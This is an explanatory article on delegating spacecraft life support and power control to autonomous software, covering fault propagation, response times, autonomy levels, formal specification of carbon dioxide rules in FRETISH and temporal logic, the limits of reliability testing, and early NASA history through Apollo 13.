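# Delegating Spacecraft Life Support and Power to AI: What Must Be Anticipated and How Hard It Is to Specify

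## What life support and power control involve, and what delegating them means

A crewed spacecraft's life support system, which NASA calls the Environmental Control and Life Support System (ECLSS), keeps cabin air, pressure, temperature and water fit for people. The power system consists of the solar arrays or other sources, the batteries, and the converters and switches that supply electricity to everything aboard. The International Space Station (ISS) is in low Earth orbit and has almost continuous radio contact with the ground, where people run much of both systems. *Overview of Intelligent Power Controller Development for Human Deep Space Exploration* (Soeder, Dever and colleagues, 2014) lists what ground controllers do for the power system. They interpret the station's status, change the power profile, adjust set points, switch equipment on and off, devise ways around faults, and watch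 trends to anticipate problems.

Delegation means giving onboard software the authority to control life support and power without prior approval from crew or ground. The main reason to delegate is that a crew near Mars is too far away to wait for Earth to answer every alarm. Software can take over only where it has been given an instruction, a model of the equipment or a learned behavior that fits the situation. How much its designers must anticipate depends on what the two systems do, how they affect each other, and how quickly they go wrong.

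### What the two systems do

A life support system purifies the atmosphere, controls its pressure and composition, controls temperature and humidity, recovers and manages water, handles waste and responds to emergencies, according to *The Impacts of Cabin Atmosphere Quality Standards and Control Loads*. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) puts numbers on some of these duties. Each person needs at least 2.5 litres of water a day. The cabin has to stay between about 18 and 27 °C, and the oxygen the crew breathes should have a partial pressure of 145 to 155 mmHg. (The partial pressure of a gas is the part of the total pressure that this gas contributes. Air at sea level has a total of about 760 mmHg.)

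These ranges constrain one another. NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments*, a chapter of the agency's standard for human spaceflight, allows a total cabin pressure from 34.5 to 103 kilopascals, the upper end close to sea level. But at low pressure, oxygen has to make up a larger share of the air for the crew to get enough, and oxygen-rich air feeds fires. Humidity has a lower limit of 25 per cent partly because drier air lets static electricity build up, which can shock a person or ignite something. Software that changes one of these values therefore has to check several others.

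One example of life support machinery is the station's Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly, which NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* describes. It works with pairs of beds. Cabin air first passes through a drying material, then through zeolite, a mineral that holds carbon dioxide on its surface. The cleaned air picks its moisture up again on the way back to the cabin. Meanwhile, a heater warms the other zeolite bed and a valve opens it to the vacuum of space, so that it releases the carbon dioxide it has collected. When the working bed is full, the valves turn and the beds swap roles. The unit uses up no supplies, but it stops working without electricity.

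*Issues in Integrated Health Management of Life Support Systems*, by Kortenkamp, Biswas and Manders, describes a four-stage water recovery system tested at NASA's Johnson Space Center. A biological stage removes organic compounds. A reverse osmosis stage then pushes the water through a membrane, making about 85 per cent of it clean enough for washing. An evaporator recovers water from the remaining brine, and a final stage makes the combined streams fit to drink. The oxygen generator splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, so a water shortage can eventually cause an oxygen shortage.

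The power system handles generation, storage, distribution and protection. *An Autonomous Power Controller for the NASA Human Deep Space Gateway*, by Csank, Soeder and colleagues, describes a design for a deep-space vehicle in which solar arrays feed a main switching unit through a regulator. The switching unit charges a battery in sunlight and draws on it in shadow. It also feeds smaller distribution units, which supply individual pieces of equipment, called loads. Each load sits behind a solid-state switch that opens when the current is too high. The vehicle has two such channels, and cross-connections let either one supply the other's distribution units.

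### How a fault travels from one system to the other

Suppose a short circuit trips the switch that feeds a coolant pump. The pump stops, and heat from the electronics no longer reaches the radiators outside. A person or an automatic system must then switch equipment off before it overheats. The carbon dioxide removal unit heats its own beds, so switching it off saves power and reduces the load on the cooling system. A rule based only on power and temperature might therefore switch it off early, and carbon dioxide would start to build up in the cabin because of an electrical fault in a different part of the ship. The loss of cooling can also affect the power system, since power equipment needs cooling too. *International Space Station Electrical Power System* lists a pump unit and a radiator among that system's own parts.

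Something close to this happened to the two cosmonauts of Soyuz 23 in October 1976. According to NASA, they had less than two days of battery power left after a failed docking, and they turned systems off to save it. The capsule came down at night in a freezing lake. The crew waited inside with systems still off, then also had to close the ventilation when a waterlogged parachute dragged the capsule under. Rescuers found them alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide. The closed ventilation was also a factor, so the case does not isolate the effect of the power shortage. It does show that a sensible decision to save power, combined with an unplanned event, can end in a life support failure.

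Problems can also spread in the other direction, from water to power. In the test system that Kortenkamp and colleagues describe, the evaporator normally handles only the 15 per cent of the water that reverse osmosis leaves behind. If the membrane fails, the controller can send all the water through the evaporator, which then has to process nearly seven times its usual volume and uses much more energy. This repair works for the water system, because the water stays drinkable, but the battery runs lower during each pass through shadow, and the power system may have to switch something else off. Kortenkamp and colleagues call power the "common thread" of life support for this reason, and they argue that the software must monitor power consumption along with air and water.

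Some couplings also give little warning. The zeolite that captures carbon dioxide loses capacity when it takes up moisture, and UC Davis' *HOME*, the page of a research institute on deep-space habitats, notes that a leak can supply that moisture while nobody is aboard. The damaged unit's switch and temperature readings might look normal until a crew arrives and begins exhaling carbon dioxide.

### How much time each fault allows

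A short circuit can do damage within milliseconds, so the switch nearest to it has to open by itself. Because this fast layer contains the fault first, Csank and colleagues can allow the power controller above it several seconds to respond. The vehicle manager, one layer further up, works to a schedule that on the ISS typically covers the next 24 hours. Soeder and colleagues' architecture also puts the fastest control loops closest to the hardware. A water shortage develops more slowly. Four people need at least 10 litres a day to drink, so a reserve of 100 litres would last them ten days without any water recovery.

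Carbon dioxide lies in between, and a calculation shows where. Take four people in a sealed cabin of 100 cubic metres, each exhaling about 1 kg of the gas a day. Four kilograms is about 91 moles. The ideal gas law gives the rise in partial pressure as

Δp = nRT/V = (91 × 8.314 × 295) / 100 ≈ 2,230 pascals ≈ 17 mmHg per day,

at a cabin temperature of 22 °C (295 kelvin). A rise of 6 mmHg then takes a little over eight hours.

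The assumed 1 kg of carbon dioxide per person per day is close to NASA's figures of 1.04 kg for a day that includes exercise and 0.91 kg for a day without it. But the rate varies widely within the day, and a person exercising hard produces about eleven times as much per minute as a person asleep. With all four people asleep, the same increase of 6 mmHg would take about 13 hours.

The rise of 6 mmHg is twice NASA's current limit of 3 mmHg, averaged over one hour, and it adds to the carbon dioxide already in the cabin. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) reports that levels on the ISS typically run from 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg. Starting from 2.3 mmHg, the example cabin reaches 3 mmHg in about an hour and about 7.9 mmHg after eight hours. Past crews have reported headaches from about 2.8 mmHg, and fatigue, poor sleep and nausea above 4.5 mmHg. However,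 NASA cites several ground studies that found no loss of mental performance at the levels spacecraft now maintain, so a crew an hour or two into such a failure can probably still deal with it.

Oxygen is less urgent, because exhaled carbon dioxide would harm the crew of a sealed cabin well before oxygen ran short. The same four people use about 3.3 kg of oxygen a day, so the pressure of the oxygen they inhale would take roughly thirty hours to fall from its normal 149 mmHg to 127, a level that NASA says has shown no ill effects on Earth.

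The calculation assumes that the air mixes evenly. In weightlessness it mixes only if fans move it, and exhaled gas can gather around a person where a fixed sensor does not detect it. The rule is also hard to write because the 3 mmHg limit applies to normal operation. NASA leaves the values for abnormal conditions to each programme, since they depend on how long the exposure lasts, what the crew has to do and what medical care is available. NASA (2017) had likewise removed carbon dioxide from its general table of maximum contaminant concentrations, saying that the gas did not fit the scheme. The standard does not specify how bad the air may become before the software must sacrifice something else.

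How much controllers on Earth can help depends on the spacecraft's distance. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a reply from the ground arrives at least 2.6 seconds after the event it answers. That is too late for the first response to an electrical fault, but controllers can't respond fast enough for that even in low Earth orbit. For problems that develop over minutes, such as a slow rise in temperature, they can still work with a lunar crew much as they do with the station's crew.

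On a Mars mission, however, a message and its reply take 6 to 44 minutes in total, according to Soeder and colleagues. An electronics box without coolant, a fire or a fast leak may well be too late to fix by the time the first reply arrives. Even the carbon dioxide failure becomes harder to handle, because diagnosis rarely takes only one question. Five exchanges at the longest delay take 3 hours and 40 minutes, during which carbon dioxide in the example cabin rises by about 2.6 mmHg, close to NASA's limit of 3. Mission control would still have time to help with water problems and slow wear in pumps and filters. The crew cannot simply take over mission control's role, since Soeder and colleagues expect that the astronauts on such a voyage will not be experts in each subsystem.

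### Containing a fault and coordinating the response

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) means noticing a fault, finding its source and restoring the function. The prototype power controller of Csank and colleagues illustrates these steps. To detect faults, the software looks for tripped switches, compares sensor readings with an estimate of the system's state to catch false readings, and checks for a "heartbeat", a regular signal from each device that confirms it is still communicating. Isolation means identifying the faulty line or component and disconnecting it from the rest. For recovery, a planner finds a new configuration from the parts that still work and requests a new forecast of available energy. If demand is still too high, the planner switches off electrical equipment in order of priority, which is called load shedding.

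Csank and colleagues describe the process as movement between three states. In the normal state, the controller follows its plan. A fault puts the system into an emergency state, and the controller then tries to reach a "restorative" state, which is stable but may leave some equipment unpowered. From there it works back to normal. The controller commands only the steps toward recovery. A second failure can send the system back into emergency at any time, and a recovery path can have a problem that nobody noticed. In the year the paper covers, the team concentrated on normal operation and on detecting and identifying faults, which is the easier part of the problem.

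Uncrewed spacecraft can respond to a fault more simply, by entering safe mode, a minimal, stable configuration in which they wait for instructions. A probe typically turns its solar panels to the Sun, switches off its instruments and keeps its radio on. The designers need only a way to detect that something is wrong and one configuration that survives most faults, so they do not have to foresee the particular fault. The spacecraft usually loses observing time, and engineers on Earth can take days to find the cause.

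Having people aboard removes most of that advantage. The crew go on using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide, so a safe configuration must keep air, pressure, cooling and the power behind them running, which is a large part of the ship. Passive backups help for a while. Lithium hydroxide canisters, the station's reserve method, absorb carbon dioxide by a chemical reaction, but each works only once, so the stock sets the time limit. Apollo 13 ran into that limit in April 1970, after an electrical short made an oxygen tank explode. The main ship lost power as a result, and the three astronauts moved into the lunar module. NASA notes that the module carried supplies for two people for two days, but it had to support three for four days. Carbon dioxide reached 14.9 mmHg before the crew, on instructions from the ground, used plastic bags, tape and a suit hose to adapt the main ship's square canisters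 for use in the module. The module gave the crew time, but the rescue still depended on people who could improvise and on a radio link with almost no delay.

Supervisory control determines what the power is used for, which FDIR within the power system cannot do. Under this arrangement, a central controller sets targets for each subsystem's own controller. In Csank and colleagues' design, the central controller is the vehicle manager, which does not operate any hardware. The power controller sends it a forecast of available energy, which in the prototype covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. The vehicle manager then drafts a schedule of which loads run when. The power controller checks whether the schedule would overload a line or overdraw the battery, and carries it out if it passes.

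The vehicle manager sends the power controller its load-shedding priorities with that schedule. When a fault occurs, the controller drops loads in that order, even though conditions may have changed since the order was set. A carbon dioxide unit that could safely pause for an hour when the cabin air was fresh may need to be the last load dropped after a night of poor ventilation. The vehicle manager has the vehicle-wide information needed to revise the priorities. It also handles faults that appear in several subsystems at once, but only to the extent that its designers have described how those subsystems interact.

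### Degrees of delegation

Authority can pass to software in stages. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) propose a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the onboard software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode when it detects an anomaly | Ground decides everything else |
| 1 | Also reports its assessment of the spacecraft's condition | Ground |
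| 2 | Also forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Ground |
| 3 | Carries out its own remedies for faults and risks; proposes plans for the mission | Software for faults, ground for mission plans |
| 4 | Also carries out mission plans and reports the results | Software, with regular monitoring from the ground |
| 5 | Also sets the aims and limits of the mission | Software, with occasional oversight |

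Level 1 is the closest to a system that only raises alarms. For life support and power, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 a person reads the proposed remedy and may notice that it would switch off the air supply, but at Level 3 the remedy takes effect before a person reads it.

Baker and Phillips wrote the scale mainly to explain satellites to lawmakers and the public, and it fits a crewed ship only roughly. It doesn't account for a crew, who could approve a plan when Earth is too far away. It also gives a whole spacecraft one level, although the response times above require different levels for different faults. A circuit breaker has to act without approval on any vehicle. A failing carbon dioxide unit leaves time to wake an astronaut and ask, and a failing water processor leaves time to ask Earth, even from Mars. The power controller that Csank and colleagues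 describe would sit at about Level 3, since it reconfigures the network, sheds loads and then notifies the vehicle manager. The vehicle manager would sit somewhat higher, because it makes critical decisions until the ground can give guidance.

Moving up the scale also changes what designers have to supply. Level 0 needs thresholds and one safe configuration. From Level 2 up, the software needs a way to judge what a set of readings means and how a remedy would affect the rest of the ship. Baker and Phillips call this "contextualizing situations", which includes extending past experience to new cases and coping with unforeseen circumstances. They suspect it is the hardest human function to automate.

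## How many situations there are, and what a specification must say about them

Software that acts without human approval needs a specification that states what it must do and must never do, precisely enough for engineers to test the software against it. The specification must contain more when more situations call for different responses. A situation is a combination of equipment condition, operating mode, crew activity and available resources.

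### Counting the combinations

For this calculation, suppose a life support and power system has 60 components, each of which can fail in three ways. A valve, for instance, can stick open, stick closed or leak. A real ship would be more complicated. *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* (Watson, Johnson and Trevino) puts the number of high-level functions on a crewed interplanetary craft at about 525.

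Sixty components with three failures each give 180 single faults. A pair of faults means two different components and one of three failures for each:

C(60, 2) × 3² = 1,770 × 9 = 15,930

Here C(60, 2) is the number of ways to choose two things from sixty. Three faults at once give C(60, 3) × 3³ = 34,220 × 27 = 923,940 combinations. The right response may also depend on what the ship is doing, so suppose there are 20 operating contexts, such as "in shadow, crew asleep" or "docking".

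| Faults at once | Combinations | Combinations in 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 15,930 | 318,600 |
| 3 | 923,940 | 18,478,800 |

An engineer who spent ten minutes on each entry in the last column would need more than 1,500 working years.

The 18.8 million count is an upper bound on the responses that these faults could require, and the software probably needs far fewer. Some faults don't affect each other, such as a stuck valve in the galley and a dead radio amplifier, so the software can deal with each as if the other had not happened. Many faults also share a response. If coolant stops flowing because the pump's motor burns out, its switch opens or its filter clogs, the software can start the other pump.

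If the designers sort the 180 faults by the function each one disables and end up with 15 lost functions, there are 15 single losses, 105 pairs and 455 triples, or 11,500 cases across 20 contexts. One engineer could review them in about a year. But this reduction is valid only if the sorting is right, and the original count already left out partial failures, four faults at once, and every problem that starts without a broken part.

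### Where classes and small combinations break down

Software testers also face very large numbers of combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Testers reduce such numbers by grouping values into equivalence classes, on the assumption that software that handles one value in a class correctly will handle the others correctly too.

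They can also test only small combinations of factors. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues studied how many conditions had to coincide before a program failed, analyzing 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and comparing them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six conditions. Among 109 medical device recalls described in enough detail, testing every pair of settings could have caught 97 per cent of the flaws. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes one of these flaws, in a device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

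This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. One tool covers every pair of values in the 20-input device with 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. The evidence also comes from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur and might never reach such a database.

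The method is also harder to apply when the factors are broken parts. It normally needs few tests because each test sets all 20 inputs, and so covers 4,845 combinations of four inputs at once. In the example system, each component has four states, three of them faults. If a test generator used the four states equally often, a typical test would have 45 of the 60 components broken, which is more than any software could handle. The generator therefore has to limit the number of faults in each test, and this takes away much of the reduction in the number of tests. Testing small combinations works better for modes, settings and crew activities, but even for planning software the results were mixed. On the Remote Agent, which planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80 per cent of the bugs in the planner's correctness and its ability to reach a plan, but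 only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

Shared causes undermine both methods. If one electrical line feeds the coolant pump, its backup and the flow sensor, a single short circuit produces three faults together. The class "coolant has stopped" contains this case, but its standard response, starting the backup pump, does not work because the backup has lost power too. If a line feeds eight devices, one ordinary short circuit produces a combination of eight faults. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, conclude that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and their failures interact simply. Designers can partly meet these conditions, for example by feeding the two pumps from separate lines, but life support and power share too much to be separated completely.

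The order of events also matters, even when the faults are the same. Suppose the valve that opens a carbon dioxide bed to space sticks open. If the software notices before the beds swap roles, it can cancel the swap, but if the swap comes first, cabin air flows into a bed that is open to space. Counting each possible order separately would multiply the number of triples by six, to about 111 million. Kuhn and colleagues accept that their method may work less well for real-time software, where failures can depend on sequences of events.

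Slow degradation does not fit naturally into a count of situations. A removal unit that loses 1 per cent of its capacity each week has about 77 per cent left after six months, which may be enough for three people asleep but too little for four people exercising. A designer can define anything below 80 per cent as a fault, but the software will then treat 81 per cent as healthy, whatever the crew is doing.

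### Problems that start without a broken part

Even a complete list of equipment faults would leave gaps, because a sensor can report a problem that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, describes checks from her team's work on uncrewed aircraft. Software can test whether a reading is within the sensor's range, changes at a physically possible rate, and agrees with related sensors. For example, an altimeter that shows an aircraft falling faster than gravity allows must be wrong.

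In the four-person cabin of the previous section, carbon dioxide rises by about 0.7 mmHg an hour, so a jump of 3 mmHg in one minute looks like a sensor fault. It could also come from an astronaut breathing beside the sensor in still air. A check that rejects fast changes would then discard a reading that is correct for that astronaut. Such checks take work to write. Rozier's team used six logical formulas and a network of probabilities to distinguish five possible failures of one magnetometer, an instrument that measures magnetic fields.

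Crew actions can create a hazard even when every device works as designed. Suppose an astronaut turns off a noisy fan to sleep, and exhaled carbon dioxide builds up around the bunk, where the sensor can't detect it. The designers have to decide whether the software may turn the fan back on against the astronaut's wishes.

Mode changes alter what counts as a failure. Watson and colleagues point out that the leak rate a ship can tolerate depends on how soon it will be home. A ship leaking 1 kg of air a day loses 7 kg if the crew lands in a week and 500 kg if they land in 500 days. A fixed threshold would either raise false alarms near the end of the voyage or miss a fatal leak near the beginning.

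Controllers that each work correctly can still conflict over resources. An oxygen generator and a drinking-water controller, for example, can draw on the same tank. The generator uses water to keep oxygen at its target while the water controller holds water back to build a reserve, and neither has a rule for deciding which matters more that day. Watson and colleagues warn that subsystems can counter each other's actions until the whole vehicle fails.

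After a power cut, systems also need to restart in the right order. Coolant should flow before the electronics heat up, and the fans should run before anyone trusts a carbon dioxide reading. If the software restarts all the motors at once, their combined starting current may trip the main switch again, even though each restart command was correct on its own.

Finally, the design may be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a horizontal velocity higher than the earlier Ariane 4's. They also cite the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled the ship. A backup computer running the same program does not protect against such an error.

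### Making "keep carbon dioxide safe" precise

These problems can enter a specification through a single requirement, such as the first draft "Keep carbon dioxide safe." That draft includes no amount, place or time period, so two engineers could disagree about whether the software had met it.

The second draft uses NASA's limit for carbon dioxide: "Keep the one-hour average in the cabin at or below 3 mmHg." An engineer can now check whether the system meets the limit, but an average can hide a peak. Fifty-five minutes at 1 mmHg and five minutes at 25 mmHg average exactly 3. Also, no software can guarantee this limit, because carbon dioxide will exceed it if both removal units break.

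The third draft therefore specifies actions: "When anyone is aboard, and the one-hour average exceeds 3 mmHg or a reading stays above 6 mmHg for five minutes, start the backup removal unit within one minute. If the air has not recovered after four hours, sound the alarm." All the figures except the 3 mmHg are illustrative. Four hours without any removal would add about 2.8 mmHg in the example cabin. An AI following this draft would start the unit's heaters even while an astronaut had both hands inside the unit to repair it. The draft also gives no guidance for a power shortage.

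The fourth draft adds an exception and a priority: "Do not start the backup unit while the crew has locked it for repair; sound the alarm instead. If power is short, switch off experiments and water processing before the removal unit."

The next step is structured English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH and generates formulas from them. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, list its fields: the scope (the operating mode), the condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. A first attempt might be:

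`whenever high LifeSupport shall eventually satisfy !high`

The exclamation mark means "not", and `high` stands for the condition in the third draft, that carbon dioxide is over one of the two limits. The sentence looks reasonable, but "eventually" has no deadline, so software that cleaned the air three weeks later would comply. A better version has three parts:

`in crewed mode whenever high & !locked LifeSupport shall until recovered satisfy backup_on`

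`in crewed mode whenever (high & locked) | overdue LifeSupport shall immediately satisfy alarm`

`in crewed mode whenever high & power_short LifeSupport shall immediately satisfy low_priority_off`

`&` means "and", and `|` means "or". `Recovered` means that the average has fallen below 2.5 mmHg and no reading exceeds 6. The gap between 2.5 and 3 stops the unit from switching on and off every few minutes. `Overdue` means that `high` has lasted four hours, and `backup_on` means that the software is commanding the unit to run.

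Whoever writes a requirement in FRETISH must also choose between "whenever" and "upon", which applies only at the moment a condition becomes true. Etumi and colleagues first used "whenever" in their pattern for mission phases, then changed it to "upon" after discussing it with experts.

Temporal logic turns the same rules into formulas about a sequence of steps, here one minute each. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step, now or later", and X means "at the next step". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and p → q means "if p, then q". b W r means that b stays true until r becomes true, or forever if r never does. W is called "weak until" because the ordinary "until", U, also requires r to become true at some point.

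With h for `high`, the first attempt becomes G(h → F ¬h). Let c mean that someone is aboard, m that the crew has locked the backup unit, b that the software is commanding it to run, and r that the air has recovered. The first of the three rules, slightly simplified, becomes

G((c ∧ h ∧ ¬m) → (b W r))

In words: at every step, if someone is aboard, carbon dioxide is high and the unit is unlocked, then the software runs the unit until the air recovers. Weak until is the right choice because the software can run the unit but cannot guarantee that the air will recover. The formula still contains a dangerous omission. If an astronaut locks the unit ten minutes after it starts, the software must go on running it. The corrected formula is

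G((c ∧ h ∧ ¬m) → (b W (r ∨ m)))

so that either recovery or a lock ends the obligation. The other two rules are G((c ∧ ((h ∧ m) ∨ o)) → a) and G((c ∧ h ∧ p) → s), where o means `overdue`, a the alarm, p a power shortage, and s that the low-priority equipment is off.

LTL counts steps and has no clock, so all the durations are in the definitions of h, r and o. According to Etumi and colleagues, the current version of FRET cannot express real-time limits either. If a programmer calculates the hourly average wrongly, the software could therefore satisfy every formula and still harm the crew. The rules also don't cover an empty ship, whose air has to be clean before the next crew arrives, or a fire, when running more equipment may be a mistake.

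### Why writing the specification takes so long

Rozier describes several automated checks that can detect some errors in formulas. Satisfiability checking tests whether any sequence of events could meet the specification. Vacuity checking finds rules that pass only because their condition never occurs, as when a mistyped sensor name leaves `high` permanently false. Coverage checking identifies which parts of the system's behavior the formulas don't address.

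Realizability is stricter than satisfiability. Rules are realizable if some software could obey them whatever the equipment and crew do. Suppose the power team adds the rule G(p → ¬b), which keeps the backup unit off during a power shortage. The combined rules are satisfiable, since a voyage with no shortages would meet them all. But they are not realizable, because a power shortage and high carbon dioxide could coincide, and the software would then have to run the unit and also keep it off. The written contracts for NASA's planned Gateway station deal with clashes between subsystems. Rozier notes that, in the worst case, the computing time for a realizability check grows as an exponential of an exponential of the specification's size. The check also cannot reveal whether 3 mmHg was the wrong number.

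Patterns are meant to reduce the work of writing requirements. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements for space robots and related aerospace systems from 14 publications and rewrote them in FRETISH. Of these, 41 fitted existing patterns from robotics and 52 fitted variations of them. The team added five patterns, covering mission phases, sending data, restoring a lost connection, staying inside an area and keeping out of one. They report that the original English often omitted timing, so they had to infer it. Twenty-five of the 116 use a "delayed reaction" pattern, which, like the first attempt above, sets no deadline.

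Translation can also lose the meaning of a clear English sentence. One source describes an inflatable module for the ISS that may use only standby and safe modes during rendezvous. The catalogue's version requires the module to "eventually satisfy STANDBYMODE & SAFEMODE". Read literally, this requires both modes at once and forbids no others. "Always satisfy standby or safe" would be closer to the English. An automatic check could catch the contradiction only if someone had also specified that the two modes exclude each other.

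For life support, the catalogue's most serious gap is in the subjects it covers. Almost all of the five experts whom Etumi and colleagues consulted noticed that it had no patterns for error handling, fault tolerance or recovery. The team found only one requirement about managing a resource such as battery charge, and it was for a small camera robot. Their sources dealt mostly with robots, so other documents may contain what is missing.

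Rozier argues that specification is the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. In one study of automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs to a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for violations of a formula. The checking itself took less than 10 hours. A larger study needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each, or about 135 hours in total. These figures are indirect evidence for her argument, because the inputs included the model of the system as well as the formulas, and because the figures compare human labor with computer time. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), also concludes that a lack of clear, usable requirements is a significant bottleneck for verification.

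Each alternative that Rozier reviews needs some other source for what the designers intended. Mining a specification from code works only if the code already exists, and it will copy the code's mistakes. Extracting one from English is quick, but it is hard to measure how closely the result matches what the designers meant. Current language models can help with the notation by drafting formulas from English, but someone would still have to supply the four-hour deadline and the repair lock, or the model would have to make them up. Training a controller on rewards or examples requires someone to make the same decisions when choosing those rewards or examples.

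### Why testing cannot replace it

Running the software until everyone trusts it cannot replace the formulas, because testers need to know what result to expect. NIST's *Our Research Program* confirms that software testing normally requires such an expected result, called an oracle, for every test. If nobody has decided what should happen when the crew locks the backup unit, testers cannot tell whether the software handled that case correctly.

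The second obstacle is statistical. Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than r, testers need a run so long that software with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r

If the acceptable risk of a dangerous software failure over a three-year mission (about 26,300 hours) is one in a thousand, r is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and T is about 79 million hours. The software would have to run for about 9,000 years without failing.

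The argument goes back to 1993, when Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applied the same exponential model to software such as flight controls. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a single copy that just meets it would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

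Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as its programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Every repair also produces a new program, and the old program's failure-free hours are only indirect evidence of the new one's reliability.

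Simulation relaxes one assumption, that testing happens in real time. The 9,000 years equal 3,000 three-year missions, which 100 computers could complete in about 33 days if each ran simulations 1,000 times faster than reality. Butler and Finelli recognized this possibility for slow systems. If a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, their million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They set the case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second and checking each answer takes time, but much of life support is slow enough to benefit.

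However, the 3,000 missions are evidence only about the simulated ship, which has just the leaks, sensor errors and crew habits that its builders programmed, at frequencies they had to estimate. *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) recommends thousands or millions of randomized runs with combined failures, but acknowledges that it is hard to test every situation in deep space, where people have little experience. The runs must also cover whole missions, because a constant failure rate is a poor assumption for equipment that wears out. No one can watch 9,000 simulated years, so a program has to judge each run, which requires a precise specification of failure.

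Prior evidence can shorten the test further. If the same software has run for many years under the same conditions, those hours count toward the test. A proof that it obeys the carbon dioxide formulas would also rule out some possible failures. But Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For example, Ariane 4's successful flights were not evidence of how its software would behave at Ariane 5's higher velocities.

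Another option is to have three separate teams each write a version of the program, then have the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. The teams also work from the same specification, so if it omits the repair lock, all three versions may vote to start the heaters.

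## 1966 to 1995: automation planned for space stations and then removed

The first engineers to design recycling life support avoided most of this specification work by leaving diagnosis and repair to people. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) traces NASA's plans to change that. By the late 1980s, NASA planned to give a space station a layered controller that would coordinate the air and water systems and find its own faults. In 1991, the agency decided to run nearly all such automation from the ground.

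### What the early designs left to people

In 1966 a crew tested a regenerative life support system, which recycles air and water, in a closed chamber. According to Jones, each process had its own controls and nothing coordinated them. This was tolerable because the chamber held so much air that its composition changed slowly. For example, if the four-person cabin in the earlier calculation had twice the volume, the carbon dioxide concentration would rise half as fast after removal stopped, and people would have twice as long to notice and respond.

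A design study of the same year, by the aerospace company General Dynamics, gave automatic controllers the job of holding pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity at set values. The crew would start the equipment up, shut it down, watch it, override it and maintain it. Jones takes the study to assume standard industrial control. A typical controller of that kind computes its correction u from the error e, the gap between the target and the sensor reading:

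u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The designer chooses a target and three constants, and does not have to list any faults. But the controller cannot diagnose why a reading is off target, so if the sensor drifts, the controller will steer the cabin to the wrong value.

Hamilton Standard, a maker of life support equipment, went a step further in a 1970 design. Its system would detect faults automatically and warn the crew, but a crew member had to find the faulty part by taking measurements with dedicated instruments. The work was probably divided this way because isolating a fault requires designers to anticipate more than detecting one does. Detection needs a threshold for each reading, while isolation needs a way to choose among all the faults that could have caused an abnormal reading. An astronaut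 would have to go to the equipment anyway to repair it.

### What Apollo 13 had prepared and what it improvised

Apollo 13 severely tested this reliance on people in April 1970. The main ship's fuel cells combined oxygen with hydrogen to make both electricity and drinking water, so when the crew lost their oxygen supply, they also lost the ship's main source of power and water.

Part of the Apollo 13 response existed before the flight. Planners had considered using the lunar module as a lifeboat, and a year earlier the Apollo 9 crew had fired a lunar module's descent engine while it was docked with the command module. The Apollo 13 crew used their own lunar module's descent engine to get onto a course for home.

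Engineers on the ground devised other parts while the crew waited, including the adapter for the square carbon dioxide canisters and a procedure for restarting the cold command module on its small re-entry batteries. By NASA's account, controllers wrote that procedure in three days instead of the usual three months.

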